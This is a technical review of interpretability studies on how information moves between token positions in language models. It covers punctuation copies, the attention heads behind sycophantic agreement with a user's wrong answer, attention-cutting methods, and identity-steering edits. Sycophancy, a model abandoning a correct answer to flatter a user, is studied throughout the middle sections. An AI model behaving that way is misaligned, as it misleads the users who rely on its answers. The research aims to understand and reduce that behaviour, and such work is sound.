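Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which by itself was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. In the example puzzle, however, the question mark is also the last token of the prompt. A GPT-style model predicts its answer from the last position, so the answer must be there by the final layers, whatever the token is. The late-layer results are therefore weak evidence about punctuation itself. A user's opinion also tends to collect at the last prompt token, as the next section explains.

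Layer 4 is more puzzling because the model did better with less information. Accuracy was high when only the question mark was kept and everything else was zeroed, but low when only the full stops were zeroed. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark, perhaps by taking attention away from it. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored one in fifteen of the remaining tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy was high when they restored few tokens and fell as they restored more.

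This fits dilution, but the restored words may also have misled the model without the full stops that separated the facts. Either way, the full stops were necessary at layer 4 only while the other words were present. Whether zeroing a position shows it to be necessary therefore depends on what else remains, and such a result doesn't establish that the position holds information found nowhere else.

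Chauhan and colleagues also found that keeping only the full stops at layer 7 was enough for high accuracy, which they interpret as a transfer from the full stops to the question mark. This result is hard to explain because the full stops in the example come before the question. The causal mask therefore keeps the question out of the full stops' states, and the zeroing erased it everywhere else. Unless the actual prompts had a full stop after the question, the model must have been able to guess many answers from the facts alone.

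Patching gave cleaner evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at a prompt's first full stop with the state at a full stop in another prompt. For example, they replaced the state after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the inserted state was just above 20% in the earliest layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was slight at every layer in Gemma.

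In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at about the layer where replacing the full stop worked best. Ma and Rui saw the same kind of shift from the rhyming word to the newline. The short peak also makes sense if later positions read the full stop soon after the sentence's content arrives there, because a later replacement would not affect them.

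### Why the models might differ

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows have to compress text early and therefore rely more on punctuation. Their table of the models doesn't fit this very well. It lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek responded to its full stops much more than Gemma did. They also mention that Gemma learned by distillation, from the predictions of a larger model. In the published version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), they describe their interpretations as speculative.

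Tigges and colleagues expected the opposite trend, with summary tokens becoming more important as models handle longer contexts. Their evidence was the growing ratio within one model, whereas Chauhan and colleagues compared three models that differ in many other ways. Ma and Rui's results don't settle the matter either, but they show that Gemma-3-27B uses the copy at the newline, so reliance on such tokens isn't limited to small models.

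Fine-tuning is another possible cause. Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights but fine-tuned the other two models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Updating every weight may have made it easier for GPT-2 to start storing facts at full stops. Before fine-tuning, it scored only 27% on a task with three possible answers, so its behaviour here depends heavily on that training.

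The Gemma result may be consistent with redundant copies on punctuation. In three layers, the punctuation contained enough information for the model to answer, yet zeroing it did little harm. Redundant copies would produce this pattern, with one set on the punctuation and another on other words. But the three layers are not consecutive, and a copy should not disappear after layer 12 and return at layer 15. The gaps suggest that accuracy also depended on how much a prompt full of zeros disrupted each layer.

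### What zeroing a whole state can show

Zeroing the state at a full stop removes whatever the state held about the sentence, along with the fact that the token is a full stop. In GPT-2 it also removes the token's position, because GPT-2 adds position information to the state at the start. DeepSeek and Gemma supply position inside each attention layer instead, so the same edit does less damage in those models. This might partly explain why GPT-2 seemed to depend so heavily on punctuation.

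GPT-2 may have needed its full stops in layers 0 to 4, even though they were not sufficient there, because later heads use them to tell where one fact ends and the next begins. The heads can't do this once the full stops' states are set to zero. Chauhan and colleagues also cite work in which punctuation acts as an *attention sink*, a position that receives a lot of attention whether or not it holds anything useful. Zeroing a sink can disrupt the heads that depend on it without removing any stored attribute.

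If accuracy falls after zeroing, something in the state mattered, but not necessarily the attribute in question. If accuracy holds up, the model may have had another copy, or later layers may have compensated for the damage. In the published version, Chauhan and colleagues give this compensation, known as self-repair, as their reason for running both tests.

In the film-review experiment, Tigges and colleagues edited the commas in two ways. Replacing each comma with an average one removed everything particular to that review but left the model with a normal-looking comma. Removing only the sentiment direction had almost the same effect on the logit difference (18% against 17%). Sentiment along that direction therefore seems to account for most of what the commas contributed to the task. The commas may still have held sentiment in some other format that this model didn't use.

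To test whether a model gets the user's job from the state at the full stop after "I am a nurse", it is better to replace that state than to zero it. The replacement should come from a prompt that differs only in the job, such as "I am a teacher". The new state still represents a full stop in the same position, so if the model starts to treat the user as a teacher, only the difference in job can have caused the change.

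## How a user's stated opinion or identity travels through a prompt

A model predicts its answer from its internal state at the last token of the prompt, so a user's opinion can change the answer only by reaching that state. Chen and colleagues measured at which layers the opinion reaches the last token and which attention heads carry it there. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

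### Three versions of one question

The questions come from science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU. Chen and colleagues wrote each one in three versions. All three end with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token has to be a letter. In their example, the right answer is helium:

| Version | What the prompt contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and four choices | (D), helium |
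| Deceptive | The same, plus the user's opinion that the answer is (B) | (B), hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but helium and hydrogen have exchanged letters | (B), helium |

The label-swapped version is a control. It moves the model's answer from (D) to (B), as the opinion does, but in this version (B) is correct. A layer or head that matters in both comparisons probably helps to choose an answer in general, while one that matters only in the deceptive version is related to the opinion.

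The researchers started with 2,476 candidate questions and kept those that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly when two choices swapped letters or contents, and got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong choice. At least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed the first two tests. The results therefore describe only cases in which the opinion changed the answer. In the other two thirds, the opinion may also have reached the last token but had too little effect to change the answer.

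### When the opinion arrives

Chen and colleagues took the last token's state from the plain run and inserted it into one of the other runs, one layer at a time. They then measured how far the answer moved back towards (D). Let $\Delta$ be the model's score (logit) for (D) minus its score for (B). The *normalized logit difference* at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

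where the target is the deceptive or the label-swapped run. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run, and patching at some layer brings it to 1. The normalized difference is then $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so the patch has undone half of the opinion's effect. A value of zero means that the patch did nothing, and a value of one means that it fully restored the original preference.

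Patching the last token at a given layer removes only the information about the opinion that has reached that token by that layer. It doesn't change the opinion's own tokens, so attention heads in later layers can still read them. A patch at layer 5 may have no effect because the information arrives later. When a patch does have an effect, the information had already arrived and later layers didn't fully replace what the patch removed.

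In the label-swapped run, the normalized difference stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the deceptive run, it began to rise around layer 12. Information about the opinion was therefore present at the last token and affecting the outcome about five layers before the model selected a letter. Chen and colleagues call the first step *opinion registration* and the second *answer retrieval*.

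Earlier researchers had mostly seen only the second step because they used the *logit lens*. This method applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In the plain run, the logit lens gave the correct letter a probability of 23% at layer 16, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, and first gave it more than 40% at layer 17. In the deceptive run, it revealed no sign of the opinion before layer 17. A copy can evidently affect the answer while in a format that the output step cannot decode.

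### The heads that bring it

To find the heads responsible, Chen and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, again only at the last token. In layers 17 to 31, the same heads mattered in both comparisons, and a head's effect in one strongly predicted its effect in the other ($r = 0.85$). In the earlier layers, they found heads with a large effect only in the deceptive run. They call these *opinion heads*. Probes trained on the opinion heads' outputs could identify the wrong answer the user had endorsed, but were much worse at identifying the correct one.

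Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads together reduced sycophantic answers from 100% (by construction, since every question they kept was one where the model gave in) to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, the same result took more heads:

| Model | Sycophantic answers after patching the strongest heads | Largest gain in accuracy from removing one head | Largest loss on plain prompts from removing one head |
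|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 13.5% with 4 heads | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral | 18.6% with 10 heads | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma | 23.0% with 10 heads, 13.1% with 20 | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The last two columns come from *ablation*, which sets a head's contribution to zero and so also removes anything else the head does. Chen and colleagues removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement by cumulatively ablating a small set of its opinion heads, with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts. The 44-point gain from a single head contrasts with Ma and Rui's couplets, where no single head had a measurable effect.

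The opinion is thus spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama, but not necessarily over more token positions. Ten heads could read the same "B", or one head could read the opinion from ten tokens.

Most of this mechanism seems to come from ordinary next-token training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base version of Llama, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned model's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), while the answer retrieval heads barely changed.

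At the last token, the opinion heads probably write something closer to "the choice the user named" than to a specific answer such as "hydrogen". In a test on trivia questions, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Outputs of answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Outputs of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that these outputs mainly contain a reference that later heads must resolve using the original prompt.

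### Other phrasings and bare pushback

The opinion heads don't depend on the answer letter. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with trivia questions that had no answer letters, with opinions that the user gave only after the model had answered correctly, and with opinions that described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". In each format, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original test. None of Llama's ten opinion heads met both of the usual criteria for an induction head, so they don't work by simply copying a repeated token.

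The overlap fell to four of ten when the user only expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), which left no preferred answer to carry. Several heads that mattered only under pushback held the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Disabling the opinion heads might therefore do little to change how the model reacts to "Are you sure?".

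### Between the opinion and the last token

The experiments patched only the last token. They show when the opinion arrives there and which heads write it, but not which positions those heads read. The paper's diagram has an arrow from the opinion token directly to the last token, but none of the experiments replaced the states at the "B", the closing bracket or the full stop after it. The heads could have produced the same curve at the last token by reading the "B" itself, a single copy at the full stop, or a dozen redundant copies.

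Half of the described opinions were ten words or longer, and usually no single word identifies the answer, so the model has to combine several words. It might do this at the end of the description, where the final word or the punctuation would then hold a copy that the model uses, much as commas do for preferences. But the opinion heads could also collect the information directly from those words. Patching the positions in between or cutting attention to them could help show which happens.

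The order of the prompt also limits how many copies there can be. In the version that Chen and colleagues wrote for the base model, the opinion follows the choices and comes only a few tokens before the closing "The answer is (". In the nurse's prompt, the question comes after the opinion, so every token of the question could hold a copy.

### Before, during and after the reply

Other studies of sycophancy read the model at different points in the conversation, so their results don't all describe the same thing.

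In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a wrong user opinion before each MMLU question, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. They applied the logit lens at the position where the model is about to answer, and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to favour the user's choice in layers 16 to 19. These layers match the answer retrieval stage well, although the logit lens would have missed it if the model had registered the opinion earlier.

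Wang and colleagues also swapped states between runs with and without the opinion, at the layer where the two differed most. In Llama this was the last layer, layer 32. Inserting the state from the run without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. But attention has finished moving information between positions by that layer, so the swap can't show which positions the opinion passed through.

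Once a model begins its reply, its own words become part of its input. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that answered correctly and were then told "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate. The paper does not state which token position the probes read.

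Genadi and colleagues compared where the tokens of the second reply attended in the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy and the 32 with the lowest. The high-accuracy heads concentrated on the user's disagreement and on the model's concession, such as "My apologies". The low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation.

Once the model has written "You are absolutely right", that concession is a new source that later tokens can attend to, even if someone then removes every trace of the user's doubt from the earlier states. This is only a plausible reading of Genadi and colleagues' result, because they treat attention weights as correlational evidence.

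They also pushed activations away from the sycophantic direction that the probes had found. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Where the push was applied | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Gemma, probes on the residual stream were almost perfectly accurate, but intervening on it gave no useful control. The probes may have found a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, or the intervention may have been too crude to affect a copy that it does use.

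Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, read an even later position, the end-of-turn token after the model's reply. They asked whether a model represents giving way on a fact the same way it represents adopting a user's opinion. A probe trained on the factual cases had an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking) of 0.91 on the opinion cases in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of sycophancy therefore seem closely related in Gemma but fairly distinct in Llama.

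By the end-of-turn token, the wording of the reply already shows whether the model gave in. Baez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the replies, without access to the model's states. On the factual cases in Gemma, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the probe. In Llama, it scored 0.88 to the probe's 0.91 on facts, and 0.84 to the probe's 0.92 on opinions. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be the wording of the reply, and we can learn little from their accuracy about how the user's view reached the answer.

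In their steering experiments on Llama, a direction fitted to opinion cases changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, while one fitted to factual cases changed it by at most 19. An edit designed for one kind of deference may therefore be much weaker against another, even at the right position.

### Whether a user's expertise travels too

The nurse's job may matter because it makes her opinion more credible. The evidence on whether models respond to such credentials is contradictory.

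Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before giving a wrong opinion. The stated level changed how often the models agreed by at most 4.4% for any model. In layer 32 of Llama, the average states for the three levels had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, and the individual states overlapped when projected onto their main directions of variation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode expertise internally.

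Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave models medical licensing questions, each followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Wrong hints attributed to the physician lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect shrank steadily as the stated source went from physician to chief resident to third-year student to first-year student, whose hints had almost no effect.

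Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The physician being a third party doesn't explain it either, because Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less often with "they believe" than with "I believe", by 13.6% on average, which should have made the physician less persuasive.

The order of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the beginning of a prompt to the end, with the text unchanged, raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. This increase seems too small to account for the whole gap, and it concerns the overall level of sycophancy rather than the difference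 between a physician and a student.

Order might matter because of the causal mask. When the hint comes last, the state at its "B" can already contain information about the question and the content of option (B), and the credential is only a few tokens away. When the opinion comes first, the states at its tokens contain no information about the question, and the model has to either carry the credential forward through the question's tokens or attend back to it from the end of the prompt. Neither group tested this explanation. The subject may also matter, since the medical ranks are directly relevant to medical questions.

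The claim that models do not encode expertise goes beyond the evidence. Final-layer states mostly serve to predict the next token, so an attribute that doesn't change the answer may leave little trace there. Expertise could still be readable at earlier layers, at the words that state it, or along directions that the projection left out. A probe for expertise at each position and layer would be a much better test.

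Joswin and colleagues may also claim too much when they say that the physician's hint erases the correct answer. Using the logit lens, they found that the hinted answer took over at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. On the questions where Gemma changed its answer, the accuracy of probes trained on prompts without a hint fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected by chance.

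Accuracy that far below chance means that the probes were reading the hinted answer instead. The correct answer may have survived at other positions, or in another format that these probes were not trained to read. The model had not lost all information about it, since in one example Gemma reasoned its way to the right acid and potassium levels despite the hint, then picked an option that contradicted its own reasoning.

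Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of authority as a vector. For each question, they subtracted the last token's state without a hint from its state with the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted answer took over. Adding this difference to an unhinted run switched between 63% and 82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions switched no more than 7%, about as few as adding a random vector. They infer that there is no general "trust this person" direction.

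The averaging may be partly responsible. Hints for different questions name different letters, so the parts of the vectors that favour those letters could cancel out. The model has also begun to retrieve its answer at that depth, so the vector for a single question may encode the chosen letter more strongly than anything about the physician. A fairer test would average only over hints that name the same letter, at a layer before answer retrieval.

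### Reading and editing a user's identity

A user usually states an opinion in one sentence, but words throughout a conversation may imply the user's identity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that found the opinion heads, built a chatbot interface that displays what the model infers about its user (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). They studied age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, using thousands of conversations in which language models played users with those attributes.

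They trained two sets of probes at different positions. For the *reading probes*, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message, replacing "age" for other attributes, and read the state at that sentence's final token. For the *control probes*, they read the state at the last token of the user's message.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
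| Reading probe, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Edit with reading probe, success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Edit with control probe, success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The appended sentence prompts the model for the attribute, so high accuracy there shows that the model can recover it from the conversation, perhaps by looking it up only then. The control probes are more informative about stored copies because they could decode the attribute at the end of an ordinary message, where nothing had prompted for it. Some of their accuracy may come from the wording of the last message, since a user who sounds like a teenager probably does so in every message.

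To edit an attribute, Chen, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the latest token's state in layers 20 to 29, and repeated this for every new token in the reply. They generated answers to 30 questions per attribute under opposite edits, such as towards "older adult" and towards "adolescent". They counted an edit as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which kind of user, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

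These edits could change the content of the reply considerably. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The edits didn't change earlier positions, so any copies of the user's original attributes there remained. A strong enough push at each new token can evidently outweigh those copies, but removing the attribute from only the latest state would leave them for later heads to read. The results also show that the most readable direction isn't always the best one to edit, since the reading probes were slightly more accurate but gave less control.

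### How localised gender and race are

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, compared many positions and layers, but for patients in medical text rather than users. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short case descriptions for given diseases. The prompts didn't mention gender, but the model made the patient female in 94% of multiple sclerosis cases and 98% of sarcoidosis cases, far above the real proportions.

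They then took the MLP's output at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at one token and layer of the disease prompt at a time. If $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the edit and $p_*$ the probability after it, their score is

$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

which is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved. Averaged over six diseases, the score peaked at the last piece of the disease's name, in layer 18. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis an earlier piece of the name worked better, perhaps because the model had already recognised the disease there. Inserting the output at its normal strength didn't make the patients male, but doubling it did so in every case for both multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis.

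Race was harder to locate than gender. Edits affected it at several tokens and in two ranges of layers, around layer 4 and layers 18 to 20. Editing one layer had less effect than it did for gender, even with amplification, and editing eleven neighbouring layers at once worked best. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model represents race in a more distributed way than gender, though they tested only one model and two diseases for race.

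Their method finds positions where inserting a new attribute is effective, not where the old attribute was stored. The suggestion that the patient is female comes from the disease's name, so it makes sense that an edit there can change the suggestion before attention carries it to later tokens. The peak at one token for gender is therefore compatible with redundant copies at later tokens.

In a second task, the same group removed gendered words from hospital notes on female patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. They inserted gender at the last token of the prompt instead, this time using the whole state from "Male" or "Female", at double strength, in layer 18. When the prompt also asked for the patient's gender, the model named the inserted one about 95% of the time. It judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often when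 the inserted gender was female than when it was male. With race, the model named the inserted one in 76% to 79% of cases, and the rate at which it judged patients to be at risk differed by 8.25 points between Black and white patients.

So an identity can influence the model from the last token as well as from the word that first suggests it. None of these studies maps a user's identity position by position. Chen, Wu and colleagues read two positions chosen in advance, and Ahsan and colleagues mapped an implied attribute of a fictional patient. For "I am a nurse", these studies don't show how many of the following tokens hold a copy of the job, or how many of those copies the model uses.

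## Telling stored copies from look-ups of the source

The opinion heads in Llama bring the user's opinion to the last token, but they could be reading it from the "B" itself or from copies on later tokens. Researchers can distinguish these cases by cutting attention along each route separately and comparing the results.

### Two cuts

Suppose again that the nurse's prompt states the opinion "B" at position 12 and ends at position 30. One cut stops position 30 from attending to position 12. The other stops positions 13 to 29 from attending to position 12 but still lets position 30 do so. Under the second cut, the tokens in between can't hold a copy of the "B" because no information from position 12 reaches them.

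In idealised cases, with the cuts made at every layer, the answer would respond like this:

| How the opinion reaches the last position | Cut off only the last position | Cut off only the tokens in between | Cut off both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up only | fails | survives | fails |
| Copies only | survives | fails | fails |
| Look-up or copies, either is enough | survives | survives | fails |
| Guided look-up | fails | fails | fails |

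In a *guided look-up*, the last position reads the source directly, but its heads need information from other positions to find it. For example, the question's tokens might mark where the user's answer is. Either cut then damages the model's answer. The same would happen if the model had to combine partial information from a copy with partial information from the source, so telling the two cases apart requires a further test.

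Studies often make only the first cut, which blocks only one of many routes. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the indirect routes between two tokens their *runway*. In the nurse's prompt, information can travel from position 12 to position 30 through any subset of the 17 tokens in between, so a model with at least 18 layers has $2^{17}-1 = 131{,}071$ indirect routes and one direct one. Most of the indirect routes must carry almost nothing, but the last position has less control over them than over the direct one. Although it can give the source a low attention weight, it can't separate the source's contribution from everything else an intermediate token holds.

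*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When the question came last, blocking the answer position from reading it lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The answer position could still get information about the question indirectly, through the punctuation and formatting tokens that followed it. The drop therefore measures what the direct look-up adds to this indirect route, not how much the answer depends on the question overall.

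The same caution applies to factual recall. Geva and colleagues stopped only the last position from attending to the subject of queries such as "Beats Music is owned by". In GPT-2, the attention layers' contribution to the last position favoured the predicted answer for 68.2% of queries without this block and 30.2% with it. Copies of "Beats Music" at the words after it may explain some of the remaining cases, but the model could also have guessed a company from "is owned by".

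A cut must also cover enough layers. If position 30 reads the "B" at layer 10, a cut from layer 15 onwards comes too late. Because of this leakage, Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers at a time. When they blocked only a single layer in GPT-2, stopping the last position from reading the words outside the subject hardly changed the prediction. Blocking wider windows of layers had larger effects.

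Finally, the source may span several tokens. Geva and colleagues let the last position in GPT-2 read only one token of the subject. If that token was the subject's last, the prediction usually held. Otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. For "Beats Music", this means the last position reads "Music", whose state already contains information about "Beats". So even a direct look-up can depend on copying within the source phrase.

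### Removing a weight before or after the softmax

There are two ways to stop one position from attending to another, the source. Geva and colleagues mask the source by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. *Map the Flow* (2025) does the same in models that answer questions about videos, and *Back to the Question* (2026) does it to test how irrelevant images cause errors. The other way is to compute the softmax as usual and then set the source's weight to zero.

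These differ because the softmax makes the weights add up to one. If it can't give any weight to the source, it gives more to everything else. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that a head normally gives to the source, $v$ the information it would transfer from there, and $r$ the total contribution of all the other positions. The head's output is then

$$\underbrace{\alpha v + r}_{\text{no cut}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{r}{1-\alpha}}_{\text{masked before softmax}} \qquad \underbrace{r}_{\text{zeroed after softmax}}$$

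For a small $\alpha$ the choice barely matters, but for a head that concentrates on the source it matters a great deal:

| Normal weight on the source | Other contributions after masking | Other contributions after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 times as large | unchanged |
| 0.3 | 1.43 times as large | unchanged |
| 0.95 | 20 times as large | unchanged |

The last row is plausible, since Ma and Rui found heads in Gemma-3-27B that gave a rhyming word weights of 0.95 to 0.99. If masking that word in such a head changes the answer, the cause may be the missing information or the twentyfold increase in the other weights. Zeroing the word's weight avoids that confusion, but it leaves the head with only 5% of its usual total weight, which never happens in normal operation, so it has side effects too.

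Geva and colleagues found a related side effect when they blocked the last position from reading the first token of a prompt. The probability of the answer fell substantially, whatever that token was. This would be expected if the first token is an attention sink, because the attention it normally receives has to go elsewhere after masking. When they left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. These are relative changes, so a 60% drop would take a probability of 0.5 to 0.2. In GPT-J, blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20% with the first token blocked and by less than 5% with it visible, so most of that effect evidently had little to do with the words' meaning.

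*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which adapted the method to a different kind of language model, lists two further limits. Cutting may miss information that travels by many weak routes, and it doesn't show what information a route carries. For example, a drop after cutting attention to "nurse" could mean that the model lost information about the user's job, or only about where the user was describing herself.

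### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used attention cutting to study how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject. They took sentences from Wikipedia and hid the verb. For a sentence like "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies", BERT is right if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The source is "boy", and BERT needs its number at the position of the hidden verb. To cut attention, they set the chosen attention weights to zero and left the others unchanged.

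| Cut | Drop in accuracy | Layers that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Either cut below, at a single layer | almost none | |
| The verb's position can't read the noun | about 10% | 6 to 10 were enough for nearly the full effect |
| No position can read the noun | up to about 40% | largest effect from 2 to 8 |

The verb's position therefore usually doesn't need the direct route, which is good evidence that other tokens hold usable copies of the noun's number. The earlier layers in the last row also make sense if the noun's number has to reach the other tokens before the verb's position can read it from them.

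Lasri and colleagues conclude that most of the number information travels through other tokens, but their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Their broader cut blocked the direct and indirect routes together, and they didn't test blocking only the indirect route, where the verb's position can read the noun but the other tokens can't. If accuracy had survived that cut too, the look-up and the copies would be redundant, and neither could be said to carry most of the information.

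The 40% may also include damage unrelated to grammatical number. The broader cut hides everything about the noun, including its meaning, and stops the noun from attending to itself. When Lasri and colleagues erased only the number information from the noun's state, accuracy fell by at most 32%.

### Nouns and verbs encode number in different directions

For that erasure, they trained a linear probe to predict number and removed the direction it used. They then trained a new probe on the result, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the number. They did this at one layer at a time, either at the noun or at the hidden verb:

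| Layer | Drop in accuracy, number erased at the noun | Drop in accuracy, number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1% |
| 4 | 28% | 1% |
| 6 | 22% | 1% |
| 7 | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 4% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% |
| 11 | 0% | 33% |

BERT depends on grammatical number at the noun's position in early layers and at the verb's position in late ones. Removing just as many random directions had almost no effect in these layers, so the drops in performance don't come merely from damaging the states.

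At layer 8, erasing the number at the noun has little effect, and erasing it at the verb has no effect, although probes can already decode it there. After each edit, the number must still have been present somewhere else, which could have been the other position or nearby tokens. The table doesn't show which, because Lasri and colleagues erased only one position at a time.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, edited all positions in BERT together. They looked for a small set of directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that encode number at the subject, and pushed each state to the opposite side along them:

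$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h^\top b_j)\,b_j$$

With $\alpha=1$ this erases number information along those directions, and with $\alpha=2$ it turns singular into plural by reflection. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results with an exaggerated reflection ($\alpha=5$, $k=8$). At layer 8, editing every position made 84.6% of the verbs wrong, up from 8.3% before the edit. Editing only the subject made 42.5% wrong, so the model was clearly using number information from other positions at that layer.

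Lasri and colleagues also found that the model stores number along different directions for nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, perhaps because a word such as "hit" is singular as a noun but plural as a verb. In later layers, they were nearly at right angles. Erasers fitted on verbs did no harm when applied at the noun, nor did an eraser fitted on nouns when applied at the hidden verb. An eraser fitted on a mixture worked at the noun but had little effect at the verb, even though a single linear probe could read number from both.

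Hao and Linzen's edit had the same weakness. In layers 10 to 12, the directions they had fitted at the subject had no effect at any position where they applied them. When they fitted the directions at the verb's position instead, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. An edit at the right position may therefore have no effect because it uses the wrong direction.

### Names in Qwen3

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested both routes in Qwen3-8B-Base, a GPT-style model with 36 layers. They put 100 names of famous people into five prompt templates and asked the model to repeat the name. One template began "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend. Question: What is my friend's name?" Another asked which item in a list was a person's name, where the other items were "apple", "mouse" and "flute".

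They cut attention by zeroing weights after the softmax, a method they call *attention lobotomy*, so that extra attention to other tokens could not cause any damage. When they cut the final position off from the name, almost every answer was a wrong name or no name. The other tokens in the prompt, which they call context tokens, could attend to the name but had stored no copy that the final position could use. This is nearly the opposite of Lasri and colleagues' result.

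The reverse cut, which stopped the context tokens from reading the name but still let the final position read it, also caused errors. The model often answered with the right person in the wrong form, such as "George" for "Orwell". In the friend and list templates, it frequently named the wrong thing altogether, such as "Mouse" when the name in the list was "Nobel".

Both cuts damage the answer, which fits a guided look-up but also fits a model that needs both the name and a partial copy. He and colleagues separated these explanations using the attention weights. In the friend and list templates, the second cut sharply reduced the final position's attention to the name in the late layers. When they kept the cut but restored each head's weight on the name to its original value, almost all the answers named the right person again, so the context tokens had mainly been helping the final position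 find the name.

This guidance requires little attention to the name. He and colleagues restored the context tokens' attention to the name in only two layers and left it cut elsewhere. Restoring any one of the pairs 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 was enough to bring back many of the exact names, and layers 5–6 worked best overall.

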